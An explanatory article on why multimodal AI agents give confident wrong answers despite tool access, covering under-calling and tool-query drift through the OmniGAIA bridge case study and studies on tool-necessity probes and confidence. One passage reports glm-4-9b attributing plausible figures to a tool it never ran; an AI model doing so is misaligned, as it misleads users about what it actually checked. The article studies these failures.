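# Why tool access alone does not make a multimodal agent reliable: under-calling and tool-query drift

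## What does a multimodal agent do with its tools?

An omni-modal agent is an AI system that takes in images, audio, video and text, and can use outside programs, called tools, before it answers. Its core is a large language model that developers have extended to process sound and images as well as text. For example, someone might give the agent a ten-minute video and ask how old the building behind the speaker is. The agent has to identify the building from the picture or from what the speaker says, use a tool such as a search engine to find the year it was built, and subtract that year from the current one.

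Tools often make a multimodal agent more reliable because it no longer has to answer from memory. But an agent with a working search engine can still give a confident wrong answer because it never searches, or searches only for its own mistaken first guess. Following a single run from question to answer shows how this happens.

### The loop

The model first reads the question and the media. It then writes a thought, a stretch of text in which it works out what information it has and what it still needs. Next it writes either its answer, which ends the run, or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives it an input, such as a search phrase. The software around the model detects the call, pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another thought, and the loop repeats until it answers. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung,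 Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a test of household assistants, uses this loop, commonly called ReAct, for its basic agent.

The full record of one run is a trajectory. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGAIA*, the paper whose case study gave the two failures their names, write it as a list of triples:

τ = [(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)], for t = 0, 1, …, T

Here sₜ is the thought at step t and aₜ is the action, either a tool call or the final answer. The observation oₜ is whatever the tool returned, and it stays empty if no tool ran. Write x for the user's question together with the media, and hₜ for all the thoughts, actions and observations before step t. The probability that the model produces a given trajectory is then a product with one factor per step:

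p(τ | x) = ∏ₜ p(sₜ, aₜ | x, hₜ)

The observations come from the search engine or the calculator rather than the model, and they appear only on the right of the bar, inside hₜ. But the model writes aₜ, which determines whether there will be an observation at all, and the wording of its query determines what the observation will be about. The model's earlier thoughts, including the wrong ones, are also in hₜ, and every later step depends on them.

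In this arrangement, the model can answer without calling a tool. Li and colleagues used a standard instruction for the models they tested, saying that the agent "may use available tools to assist with your analysis if needed", leaving the decision about what is needed to the model.

### What a tool can supply

Some tools give the agent a closer look at material it already has. Long videos take a lot of compute to process, so a system often gives the model a reduced version, which can leave out the one detail that matters. Li and colleagues trained an agent, OmniAtlas, and gave it a tool called read_video, which loads only the stretch between a given start and end time for closer viewing. A matching tool does the same for sound, and another crops a region from a still image. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) works through videos several hours long in a similar way, starting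 with a coarse view and fetching segments for finer detail as it needs them.

Web search and a page browser let the agent find facts that the video doesn't contain, such as the year a building opened.

The remaining job is computation, for which the agent uses a code executor that runs a short program and returns the output, or an error if the program fails. The executor will subtract one year from another correctly, but the answer will still be wrong if one of the years belongs to a different building.

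These jobs are not interchangeable, and none of the tools checks the agent's answer. A search engine returns pages about whatever the agent typed, and a closer look at an image helps only if the agent looks at the right part. One task in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of how well models read scientific images, was to find a protein spot in a laboratory image and read its molecular weight off the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it fourfold, looked again and gave the correct range, 40–50 kilodaltons, in six turns. Grok 4.7 viewed images 20 times over 27 turns and drew grids and guide lines, but answered 50–70. In its last annotated view, it had marked the printed label and the tip of the arrow, and it seems to have read the weight from those instead of from the faint spot.

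### Prior, hypothesis and grounding

Suppose a fridge alarm is beeping and someone asks the smart-home assistant to stop it. The assistant can hear the beep, and it can query each device to find out whether its alarm is on.

The model's training inclines it to connect kitchen beeps with microwaves. This inclination is a *prior*, which is what the model leans towards believing before it looks at the evidence for the question. "It's the microwave" is a *hypothesis*, which the agent holds while it works and which may be a candidate answer or an identification that the answer depends on. *Grounding* means tying a claim to something in the supplied media or in a source the agent has retrieved. Here, the agent could use the direction the sound comes from, or a status reading that shows the fridge alarm active and the microwave idle.

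Jung and colleagues found agents making exactly this mistake. When a user referred to a device by its sound and the agent picked the wrong one, it had often made its choice without checking the state of any candidate, and had gone by what usually makes that kind of noise. In one of their examples an agent blamed a microwave for a refrigerator's alarm. (They use "grounding" in a narrower sense than the one above, for picking out the right device.)

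An agent needs priors, such as the expectation that microwaves beep, to know where to start. It becomes unreliable when it treats a hypothesis as an answer without checking it against evidence. How often that happens depends a lot on the model. In the same tests, Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the right device 94.0% of the time when the user named it aloud, but 74.3% of the time when the user identified it by its sound. The newer Gemini-3.1-Pro had no such drop, scoring 97.6% on the sound requests, but it fell to 72.4% on requests that depended on who was speaking, such as one about the air conditioner in "my room". These figures include errors of every kind, even plain mishearing, so they give only an upper bound on how much harm unchecked priors do.

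### OmniGAIA

An agent searching the web has far more to choose from than one controlling a handful of smart-home devices. Testing how agents handle the web requires questions that neither the media nor the web can answer alone. Li and colleagues built OmniGAIA for this purpose and published it in February 2026. Its 360 tasks come with either a video and its soundtrack or a still image and a separate audio recording, and the videos run from 20 seconds to almost 40 minutes. Their leaderboard sorts the tasks into nine domains: geography, technology, history, finance, sports, art, film, science and food. Answers are open-form, so the agent has to produce a name or a number itself instead of picking from a list.

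A mostly automatic process produced the questions. First, Gemini-3-Flash made timestamped notes on the speech, background sounds, visible text, objects and faces in the raw material. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned those notes into an event graph, a network whose points are people, places, things and events and whose links are the relations between them. The same model then used tools to search the web and a store of other media for facts one step removed from those in the graph, and added what it found. For example, it might link a building that appears in a video to the year it opened.

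To make a question, the pipeline picks a long path through the graph and obscures some of the names along it. It may replace a particular thing with its type or hide one of its attributes. One question refers to "a movable bridge" that a man in a video sees in the distance, and the agent must work out which bridge it is. If the names were not obscured, many questions would need only a single lookup. Because a name is missing, the agent has to supply it before it can look anything up, and it can supply the wrong one by relying on its prior.

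Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, then screened the questions. They threw out those that an agent could answer without perceiving the media or without using tools, and checked that each answer was correct and unique. The researchers made some of the surviving questions harder. Finally, three reviewers with graduate-level training in computer science checked every question and answer against the media and fixed small faults.

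Grading starts with an exact text match. If that fails, a language model judge compares the last twenty words of the agent's output with the reference answer. The main score is Pass@1, the share of tasks the agent gets right on a single attempt.

Gemini-3-Flash extracted the details used to write the questions, Gemini-3-Pro helped screen the questions, and both models were also tested on them. This could bias the questions towards things that Gemini models perceive well. The human review guards against wrong answers but does much less to prevent this bias.

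### Same tools, very different scores

Every model in the test had the same web search, page browser and code executor. Gemini-3-Pro scored 62.5% (225 of 360 tasks), while Qwen3-Omni, the best of the open models before any extra training, scored 13.3% (48 tasks). Access to tools doesn't explain that gap, since both models had the same ones.

Size does not explain the gap either. LongCat-Flash-Omni has 560 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is nearly nineteen times as many as Qwen3-Omni's 30 billion. It scored 11.1, completing eight fewer tasks than Qwen3-Omni. That difference is too small on one attempt to show that the larger model is worse, but the extra parameters did not bring a higher score.

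Li and colleagues compared models on the same tasks. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 4.4 tool calls per task and scored 51.7, while Qwen3-Omni averaged only 0.2 calls. An average that low means that at least about four in five of Qwen3-Omni's runs contained no tool calls, so it did not use the search engine for most questions.

Li and colleagues conclude that tool use, more than model size, is the main bottleneck. Their evidence supports much of this, but the models also differ in how accurately they perceive images and audio. A language model labelled the errors in the failed runs and found visual perception errors at a rate of 15.3% for Gemini-3-Pro and 31.7% for Qwen3-Omni. For audio, the rates were 14.4% and 33.9%. An agent that misreads a street sign will search for the wrong street, however well it searches. Differences in perception therefore explain some of the 49-point gap, but the overall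 scores don't show how much.

These scores are also from early 2026, and agents have since passed them. By July, the system in *Omni-Decision* (2026) had reached 81.4%. Agents still have plenty of room to improve on harder tests with shared tools. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), published in November, agents worked from material such as engineering schematics and clinical scans, and produced reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Each had code execution, web search, page fetching and an image viewer, and could take up to 250 turns. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, met 57% of the harder grading criteria, weighted by importance. A low score can come from poor visual perception, poor reasoning or a badly made spreadsheet as easily as from poor tool use, so finding the cause of a wrong answer requires reading the trajectory.

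Li and colleagues did that for three runs on the bridge question. One run succeeded, and they named two kinds of failure based on the other two. *Under-calling* is answering without making the tool calls needed to get the deciding evidence. *Tool-query drift* is calling tools with queries based on a wrong hypothesis, so the results never test it.

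## How did one question produce two different confident wrong answers?

The bridge question comes from a video of a man visiting the ruins at the Joliet Iron Works Historic Site in Illinois, more than 30 miles from central Chicago. He notices a movable bridge in the distance and says it reminds him of one in *The Blues Brothers*, a 1980 musical comedy set in and around Chicago. The agent has to name the bridge and work out how long it had been standing when filming began.

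The reference answer is 44 years and the Ruby Street Bridge, which crosses the Des Plaines River in Joliet. The bridge dates from 1935, and filming started 44 years later, in July 1979.

The answer depends almost entirely on identifying the bridge, and mentioning *The Blues Brothers* makes a wrong pick more likely because most people and most web pages connect the film with Chicago. Li and colleagues describe the mention as a deliberate distraction that can trigger a "Chicago-bridge prior". They published runs by three models, two of which named the LaSalle Street Bridge in downtown Chicago but gave different ages for it.

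### Qwen3-Omni answers from memory

Li and colleagues summarize this run instead of giving the model's full text. Qwen3-Omni identified a mismatch between the video and the film. The video was set in Joliet, where the man was pointing at a bridge and saying "it's going down", but the bridges the model associated with the film were in Chicago. It briefly considered whether a Joliet landmark such as the old prison, where the film opens, might suggest a local bridge. It then interpreted the question as being about the bridge in the movie, and chose the LaSalle Street Bridge. Without calling any tools, it took 1928 as the construction year and 1979 as the start of filming, both from memory, and answered 51.

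The error became fixed when the model identified the bridge in the question as the LaSalle Street Bridge. Until then, a local bridge had been one of its candidates, but all its later work concerned the LaSalle Street Bridge. A search for "movable bridge near Joliet Iron Works Historic Site" would probably have exposed the mistake. The Forest Preserve District of Will County's article *Joliet Iron Works protects cultural history* puts the site on Columbia Street, just east of the Ruby Street Bridge.

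A search to check the date would not have helped. The LaSalle Street Bridge opened on December 20, 1928, according to *Steel Shots*, a news item from the American Institute of Steel Construction, so the model had recalled the right year for the wrong bridge. A search would have confirmed that year, and the model would still have answered 51. An agent can therefore make a tool call and still under-call, which is why the definition of under-calling refers to the calls needed to get the *deciding* evidence.

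### OmniAtlas searches for the bridge it already has in mind

The second run used OmniAtlas, a version of Qwen3-Omni that Li and colleagues trained further on examples of successful tool use. It began well, placing the speaker at the Joliet Iron Works. Then it wrote that, "based on what I hear", the bridge was the LaSalle Street Bridge in Chicago, and added that it needed to verify this.

The agent first searched for "LaSalle Street Bridge Chicago The Blues Brothers filming July 1979 construction date". The search returned a list of the film's locations that included the LaSalle Street Bridge. The agent settled on 1885 as the bridge's construction year, which it credited to its search results, and ran a short program that subtracted 1885 from 1979 to get 94. It wrote that it would check the year against another source, and then that it had "clear information". It also searched for the date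 filming began. It finally answered that the bridge the man had spotted in Joliet was the LaSalle Street Bridge in Chicago, and that it had been standing for 94 years.

Here the agent committed to its error before the first search, when it named the bridge. It said it would verify the name, but it included that name in its query and searched only for information about filming and construction. No likely result could have shown which bridge was in the video.

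A little probability makes this precise. Let L be the hypothesis that the man saw the LaSalle Street Bridge, R the hypothesis that he saw the Ruby Street Bridge, and E the result of a search. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two after the search:

P(L | E) / P(R | E) = [P(L) / P(R)] × [P(E | L) / P(E | R)]

The last fraction compares how likely the search result is under each hypothesis. A list of filming locations will include the LaSalle Street Bridge whichever bridge a visitor to Joliet saw, so the fraction is about 1. The search should therefore leave the odds about the same, but the agent treated the result as support.

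The result was true, which is partly why this failure is hard to spot. A fan's guide to the locations, *The Blues Brothers (cont'd.)*, shows police boats heading under the North LaSalle Street bridge during the final chase. The bridge is in the film, but the agent needed to know whether it was in the *video*.

A search for movable bridges near the Iron Works would have tested whether the man was looking at the LaSalle Street Bridge. If he was, pages about the site should mention that bridge as nearby. They mention the Ruby Street Bridge instead, which is very unlikely under L and expected under R, so the fraction would have been far below 1. The agent could also have looked up the distance between Joliet and the LaSalle Street Bridge. The bridge in its final answer is in downtown Chicago, more than 30 miles from the man, so he could not have been looking at it.

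The year 1885 was also wrong, because there was no LaSalle Street Bridge then. According to *N. La Salle Street Marshall Suloway Bridge*, a local history page from Chicago Loop Bridges that uses the bridge's official name, the present bridge is the first at that crossing. Planning for it began in 1914, and before it there was only a tunnel, which opened in 1871. But a better search for the construction date would only have changed the answer from 94 to 51, the wrong answer that Qwen3-Omni reached without searching.

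These two runs are the most useful pair in the case study because one model is a further-trained version of the other. The training taught the model to call tools more, and in this run it did, but it still started from the LaSalle Street Bridge and used the new calls to find out more about that bridge. On this question, drift replaced under-calling. The runs show that an agent can stop under-calling without getting any closer to the answer. A single run of each model can't show that the training causes drift, and the training did raise the model's score on the benchmark as a whole.

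### Gemini-3-Pro starts with the right guess

Gemini-3-Pro first wrote that the bridge was "likely the Ruby Street Bridge in Joliet" and that it would verify the name and construction year. Its first query combined the name of the historic site with the words "Ruby Street Bridge Columbia Street east of Ruby Street Bridge". The search confirmed that the site lies just east of the bridge. Its second query was "Ruby Street Bridge Joliet year built 1935", and the result gave 1935. It then searched for the start of filming, ran the subtraction and answered 44.

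Li and colleagues describe this as "location-first" reasoning, in which the agent works out where the speaker is, finds the movable bridge nearby, and only then looks up dates. That may be what happened, but the published run doesn't show it. The agent names the bridge in the first sentence, before any search. Li and colleagues note elsewhere that Gemini models don't reveal their raw reasoning, so we can't see how the agent got from the video to the name.

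The first query comes close to the wording of the Forest Preserve District's article, and the second already contains the year it was meant to find. My best reading is that the model recalled these details, but hidden reasoning from the video could have produced the same queries.

Gemini, the successful agent, also started with a guess and put it into its queries, but its guess was right. Its first query was still better than any OmniAtlas tried, because it included the Iron Works. If Gemini had guessed a different Joliet bridge, a query that also named the Iron Works could well have turned up the Ruby Street Bridge and exposed the error. The second query was much less likely to expose a wrong guess, because it assumed the bridge was correct.

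This run shows an agent confirming a correct guess. To show an agent recovering from a wrong one, Li and colleagues would have needed a run in which the agent first guessed the LaSalle Street Bridge, searched for bridges near the Iron Works, and then changed its answer.

### Which bridge is "this bridge"?

Independent sources support the reference answer. The Historical Marker Database, a catalogue of roadside history plaques, and Route 66 News' *Ruby Street Bridge in Joliet to undergo months of repairs* both date the bridge to 1935. The database also lists a marker for the bridge about 0.2 miles from the one at the entrance to the Iron Works.

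But knowing that the man is in Joliet is not enough to identify the bridge. Shaw Local (2019), a regional news outlet, counts six lift bridges across the Des Plaines River in the city, with Ruby Street the northernmost, and several date from 1932 to 1935. An agent that searched for "movable bridge Joliet" and took the Cass Street Bridge, built in 1932, would have answered 47. To choose between the bridges, the agent has to search for the historic site or look at the video again.

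A more awkward problem is that the question itself is ambiguous. It describes a bridge that the man sees, then a bridge in the film, and then asks, "What is the name of this bridge". Li and colleagues mean the one he sees, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean the one in the film.

On that reading, the obvious answer is the 95th Street bridge over the Calumet River, not Ruby Street or LaSalle Street. Chicago Loop Bridges' *95th St Bridge* identifies it as the open drawbridge that the brothers jump in their car. That is the most famous bridge in *The Blues Brothers*, and the scene would also explain why a moving bridge reminded the man of the film. Reel Chicago's *45 years later, little-known facts about the making of The Blues Brothers* lists the same bridge as a location, along with bridges in Jackson Park and Milwaukee, but lists Joliet only for its prison.

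The choice of bridge determines the number:

| Bridge | Connection with the question | Opened or built | 1979 minus that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby Street, Joliet | Beside the Iron Works; the reference answer | 1935 | 44 |
| Cass Street, Joliet | Another movable bridge in the same city | 1932 | 47 |
| LaSalle Street, Chicago | Police boats pass under it in the film | 1928 | 51 |
| 95th Street, Chicago | The brothers jump it in the film | 1958 | 21 |

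The ambiguity partly excuses Qwen3-Omni, which explicitly took the question to be about the movie. Even then, its answer would be right only if the man meant the bridge with the police boats, which seems unlikely. An agent that reads the question this way also needs a different search to correct its answer. A page about bridges in Joliet might not have changed Qwen3-Omni's answer, but a search for "Blues Brothers bridge jump" would have led it to 95th Street.

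The ambiguity doesn't explain OmniAtlas's error. Its response explicitly named the bridge the man saw from the Iron Works, but its figure of 94 years doesn't match any bridge in the table. Gemini-3-Pro handled the ambiguity best. Its answer was the Ruby Street Bridge, with a note that the famous jump took place at 95th Street.

### How well does the explanation hold up?

Li and colleagues attribute the first failure to premature closure, settling on an answer before looking at the evidence that could decide it. They attribute the second to confirmation bias, looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. Their remedy is to establish the location first, treat early guesses as hypotheses, look for evidence against them, and calculate only after confirming the facts.

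Both descriptions fit what the agents did, but it is less certain that they explain why. Qwen3-Omni may have settled too early on an interpretation of the question, rather than on a bridge. Li and colleagues also labeled that run with a visual perception error and a reasoning error, in addition to an ineffective tool call, so under-calling is only part of their diagnosis.

In the second run, OmniAtlas attributed the name of the bridge to what it heard. Li and colleagues attribute it to general knowledge about the film. They may be right, but the model could also have misheard the speaker, in which case listening to the clip again would have been useful. OmniAtlas had a tool for doing that and instructions to use it for any unclear segment, but the published run contains no such call. Presumably the model did not treat the segment as unclear, and the instruction depends on the model detecting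 when a segment is unclear.

The comparison with Gemini-3-Pro is even weaker evidence for the remedy. Gemini is a different model, with different training and perhaps better recall of Illinois bridges, so we can't attribute its success to the order of its steps. A fair test would run the same model on the same question many times, with and without the location-first instruction.

The question's wording also differed across the runs. The version printed for Qwen3-Omni asks about when filming "began", while the other two state that it started in July 1979. This didn't affect the results, because Qwen3-Omni produced the correct year from memory. But OmniAtlas and Gemini-3-Pro each searched for a date that the question had already given them, and OmniAtlas never made the one search it needed.

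In the successful run, Gemini's answer failed the exact text match because it contained extra explanation, so it went to the language model judge, which receives only the last twenty words of the output. In the answer as printed, those words include the age and the subtraction but not the name of the bridge. The judge rightly marked the answer correct, but an agent that named the wrong bridge and reached 44 some other way could also have passed.

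The advice "location first" also seems too well suited to this question, where the location is the reliable clue and the film is a distraction. If the question had asked for the bridge in the film, starting with Joliet would have led to the wrong answer. The more modest lesson for other questions is that at least one search should start from what the video shows, without including the agent's guess.

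Li and colleagues conclude that the three runs isolate two "dominant" failure modes. The runs show very clearly that both failures exist and what they look like, but three runs on one question can't show how common either one is. The paper's wider error counts don't show this either, because they put missing tool calls and unsuccessful ones under a single label.

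## Why does an agent answer without using the tools it has?

Qwen3-Omni answered the bridge question from memory even though it had a working search engine. An agent may do this because it fails to detect that its knowledge is too weak for the question, or it may detect this and answer anyway.

The right fix depends on whether the model fails to recognize when a question is beyond its ability, or recognizes this but doesn't act on it. Better self-assessment addresses only the first problem. Most experiments that try to separate the two used text-only models, many of them small, so applying their results to agents that process images and audio requires some inference.

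### Needing a tool depends on the model

Before counting missed calls, researchers have to decide which calls were necessary. They have usually asked a person or a strong model to label each question as needing a tool or not. But one model may reliably do a multiplication that defeats a smaller one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, therefore defined need separately for each model. They ran the model ten times on each question x without tools, and set

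n(x) = 0 if all ten answers were correct, and n(x) = 1 otherwise.

A tool counts as necessary, written n(x) = 1, if the model failed the question at least once without it. The researchers then gave the model a calculator or a search tool, asked the question again, and recorded whether it called the tool. They tested four small text models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

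Need and action disagreed on 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8 to 41.8% of the factual questions. Those figures mix missed calls with unnecessary ones. The underlying counts allow a more direct measure of under-calling, which is the share of tool-needing questions on which the model made no call:

| Model | Factual questions needing a search | No call | Arithmetic problems needing the calculator | No call |
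|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 215 | 146 (68%) | 578 | 140 (24%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 153 (60%) | 834 | 581 (70%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 228 | 130 (57%) | 1,623 | 1,204 (74%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 222 | 164 (74%) | 2,085 | 1,559 (75%) |

All four models missed most of the searches they needed. Qwen3-8B did much better with the calculator, but only because it used the calculator so freely. It also made 1,526 calculator calls on problems it could reliably solve alone, and these account for 92% of its arithmetic mismatch. A general reluctance to use tools can't explain why the same model searches too little and uses the calculator too much. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator less often on problems where it needed help (25%) than on those where it didn't (31%).

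The standard for "necessary" is strict. A model that gets a question right 93% of the time will still fail at least once in ten runs slightly more than half the time, so some of these missed calls did no harm. Averaged over the four models, the share of factual questions counted as needing a tool rose from 22.5% with five runs to 28.2% with ten and 31.4% with fifteen. Questions are also counted regardless of whether a search would have found the answer. The 68% for Qwen3-8B is therefore a share of the questions on which it was unreliable alone, and its rate of wrong answers could be much lower.

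### Reading the need from inside the model

These counts don't show whether the model registered that it needed help. To find out, Cheng and colleagues looked at its hidden states. As a language model processes a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact off that list:

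P(tool needed) = σ(w_need · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w_need is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues fitted the weights on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest. They trained a second probe, with weights w_call, to predict whether the model would call the tool.

Each probe's score is a correlation coefficient, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers for most of the models. On the factual questions, it reached that level in far fewer places. The call probe did well on both arithmetic and factual questions.

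If a model called tools because it registered a need, one would expect the two sets of weights to point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between them measures this:

cos θ = (w_need · w_call) / (‖w_need‖ ‖w_call‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the directions were partly aligned on arithmetic. But in the last layers, at the end of the question, just before the model produces its first token, the cosine fell close to 0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, with final values of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on the factual questions.

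Finally, Cheng and colleagues traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, comparing whether a tool was needed, whether the probe predicted that it was, and what the model did. In most of the mismatches, the probe was right about the need but the model did the opposite, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". This often happened even when the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so the mismatches were not just borderline cases.

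That name slightly overstates the evidence. A probe shows that hidden states contain information that can predict whether a tool is needed, but not that the model uses it. On arithmetic, a probe could do well just by detecting the length of the sum, since long sums are hard. A model has to represent that length somewhere, but it could do so without representing that it will get the sum wrong. Cheng and colleagues make the related point that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible on its surface, which is mostly not true of factual questions.

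Pushing the hidden states along the call direction corrected between 66 and 100% of the missed or unnecessary calls tested, which is causal evidence for that direction. The researchers ran no such test on the need direction, because no output of the model shows its internal estimate of need, and they accept that this half of the result is only correlational. The right angle between the two directions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Probes trained on labels that often disagree will also tend to point different ways, so the cosine partly restates the mismatch between need and calls.

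Another of their experiments roughly checks the main claim. On questions held back from training, they forced the model to follow the need probe, calling the tool when the probe predicted a need and answering directly when it didn't. If the forcing always works, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate, and recognition errors can explain no more of the original mismatch than that. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, so at least 32 of the 42 points arose between recognition and action. On the factual questions it fell only from 30.5% to 19.9%, so at least 11 of the 30 points arose there, and the source of the rest is unclear. A model that never searched would mismatch on about 26% of the factual questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the minimum was 23 of 38 points on arithmetic and 13 of 29 on the factual questions.

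There is good evidence that most of the mismatch on arithmetic comes after recognition. The evidence is weaker for factual questions, which are much closer to what a search agent handles.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, asking each model whether a tool was necessary, yes or no, before it answered the question. The replies correlated only weakly with real need, at 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic and no more than 0.19 on the factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every factual question and then never searched, although it had failed at least once on 228 of them. By this measure, the failure comes at the first step, because the model doesn't report needing a tool. But asking also changed whether the models called a tool on 18 to 49% of questions, so the replies don't show how the models behave when they aren't asked.

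*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model tested was overconfident about its chances of success, but most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling them apart.

If models have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong, they could use it to decide when to search. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use it this way in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models trivia questions and measured each model's confidence in its answer, either by asking for it or from the probabilities the model assigned to its output. In a separate conversation, they asked each question again, offered a search tool that would give "reliably correct answers", and told the model to use it only if unsure.

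Pal and colleagues scored models on whether they search less often as their confidence rises. They set no confidence level below which a model should search, because models may reasonably differ on what "unsure" means. A score of +1 means that a model always searches less as its confidence rises, and 0 means that confidence and searching are unrelated. Most models scored above 0 but well short of 1. Mistral Small scored about 0 when it was asked for its confidence, as did Llama 3.1 8B when its confidence was measured from its output probabilities. Some models frequently failed to search even when their measured confidence was close to zero.

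This looks like the gap between recognising and acting, in models as large as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the two ways of measuring confidence gave different results, and Pal and colleagues accept that neither may capture what the model relies on when it acts. The model may have no single fixed confidence. The same problem also occurs without tools, so a quirk of tool-calling is a less likely explanation. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models whose stated confidence was informative but which kept answering when a heavy penalty for mistakes made declining the better choice.

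### Skipping the tool when memory is wrong

In the trivia test, a model that skipped the search could still answer correctly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) removes that possibility with 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that require a tool. The tools return invented values chosen to differ from what a model probably remembers. For instance, a share-price tool might return $247.83 where the training data suggest about $180. Another 250 control questions ask about general concepts and need no tool.

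All nineteen models in the main comparison skipped some of the calls they needed. The rate ranged from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5.4-Mini at 14.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 15.6%. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped calls more often than it made a call and then ignored the result. The models skipped calls despite strict instructions. The finance prompt told the model to call the relevant tool whenever the user wanted a specific value, and added "Do not answer from memory."

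Soni's label for skipped calls covers more than decisions to rely on memory, though. It also includes refusals and calls that the model wrote out as plain text, which never ran. The two language models that helped with the grading also counted calls to the wrong tool as skipped. Llama-3.1-8B called tools on 98.4% of the control questions, where it should have called none, yet its skip rate was 20.6%. Because it called tools so often, its skips were probably faulty calls or calls to the wrong tool, so the skip rates are best read as upper limits on under-calling.

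The opposite case is glm-4-9b, which Soni left out of the main comparison. It made no clean calls on the questions that required one, but in several answers it attributed plausible figures to a tool it had never run. A user who saw only those answers would think the model had looked the figures up.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave models real search tools and 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, plus 200 on general knowledge. As far as they knew, the models' training had ended before those dates. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general-knowledge questions, so some models are good at deciding whether to search when the two kinds of question differ this clearly.

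Mistral Small failed to search on 152 of 191 news questions, and on 90 of those it chose the option "not enough information to answer". This is probably the clearest example of a model detecting that it lacks information and still not searching, because the answer itself is the evidence and no probe is needed. Searching would very likely have helped, since the model was right on 38 of the 39 questions where it did search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan warn that the model might simply tend to abstain. But in a separate run without tools, it almost never abstained on general knowledge questions, which counts against that explanation.

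They also found that the wording of a question affects whether models search. When a news question contained a time word such as "recent" or "2025", GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time, compared with 82% when it didn't. For Grok 4 Fast the figures were 99% and 77%, and for Mistral Small 34% and 2%. So part of what looks like a model recognizing that it doesn't know the answer is a reaction to words that usually accompany searches. This would be a serious weakness on a question like the one about the bridge, which concerns a film shot in 1979 and contains no word suggesting that the answer needs looking up.

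### Why did Qwen3-Omni call so rarely?

Qwen3-Omni averaged 0.2 tool calls per task on OmniGAIA. The benchmark's screening had removed questions that need no tools, so the model was almost never right to skip them. Li and colleagues didn't directly test why it made so few calls, but some of their other results are relevant.

An agent may skip its tools because it recognises the subject too easily. If it immediately names a building or a voice, it may treat the name as settled and register no need for a tool. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) uses the term "modality shortcut" for a closely related behaviour, in which an agent barely examines the image, or makes no image-related call, and answers mainly from the text of the question or from memory. The term describes this behaviour but doesn't explain its cause.

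Li and colleagues found evidence that recognition is not the whole explanation. They gave Qwen3-Omni only the sound from each task, along with a tool that would answer questions about the picture or video. It averaged 0.5 calls of any kind, so at least half of the runs must have contained no calls. In those runs, the model answered questions about things it had not seen or asked to see, so it can't have been misled by how easily it recognised them. It could use the tools, since it averaged 2.0 calls when it received no media at all. Something in the sound may still have misled it, and no study here has varied how recognisable an object is and counted the calls that follow.

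Training is a more promising explanation. Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, giving the model the picture but requiring a tool for the sound. Qwen3-Omni averaged 0.8 calls, while Qwen3-VL, a same-sized model from the same family built for images and text, averaged 2.8 with the same listening tool. Soni found an even bigger contrast between families. Llama-3.1-70B called tools on 78% of the control questions, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B called them on none.

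These comparisons show that models of the same size use tools differently, but not which part of training causes the difference. A plausible explanation is that developers mostly train models like Qwen3-Omni on questions they can answer from the media alone, where a direct answer receives the full reward and a tool call adds nothing. This fits the results, but none of these studies tested it by changing the reward for direct answers and measuring the effect on tool calls.

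Training can also make a model call tools too often. *Act Wisely* (2026) reports that many open-source multimodal agents use tools whenever they are available, even when they could answer directly. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), two multimodal agents trained to use tools often called them on problems they had already solved without them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) estimated what a model knows from as many as 1,024 tool-free attempts per problem. It attributes much over-calling to models underestimating their knowledge near the limit of what they can do. Under-calling is therefore not a general property of multimodal agents, and training a model to call tools doesn't teach it when a call is needed.

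Permissive prompt wording, the remaining possible cause, is neither sufficient nor necessary for under-calling. The OmniGAIA prompt includes the phrase "if needed", which a model could easily interpret as permission to skip the tools. But Gemini-3-Flash received the same wording and called tools freely. OmniAtlas also had that wording in its prompt and made far more calls than Qwen3-Omni, although its prompt included an added note about re-examining unclear media. Soni's models skipped calls even under instructions that forbade answering from memory.

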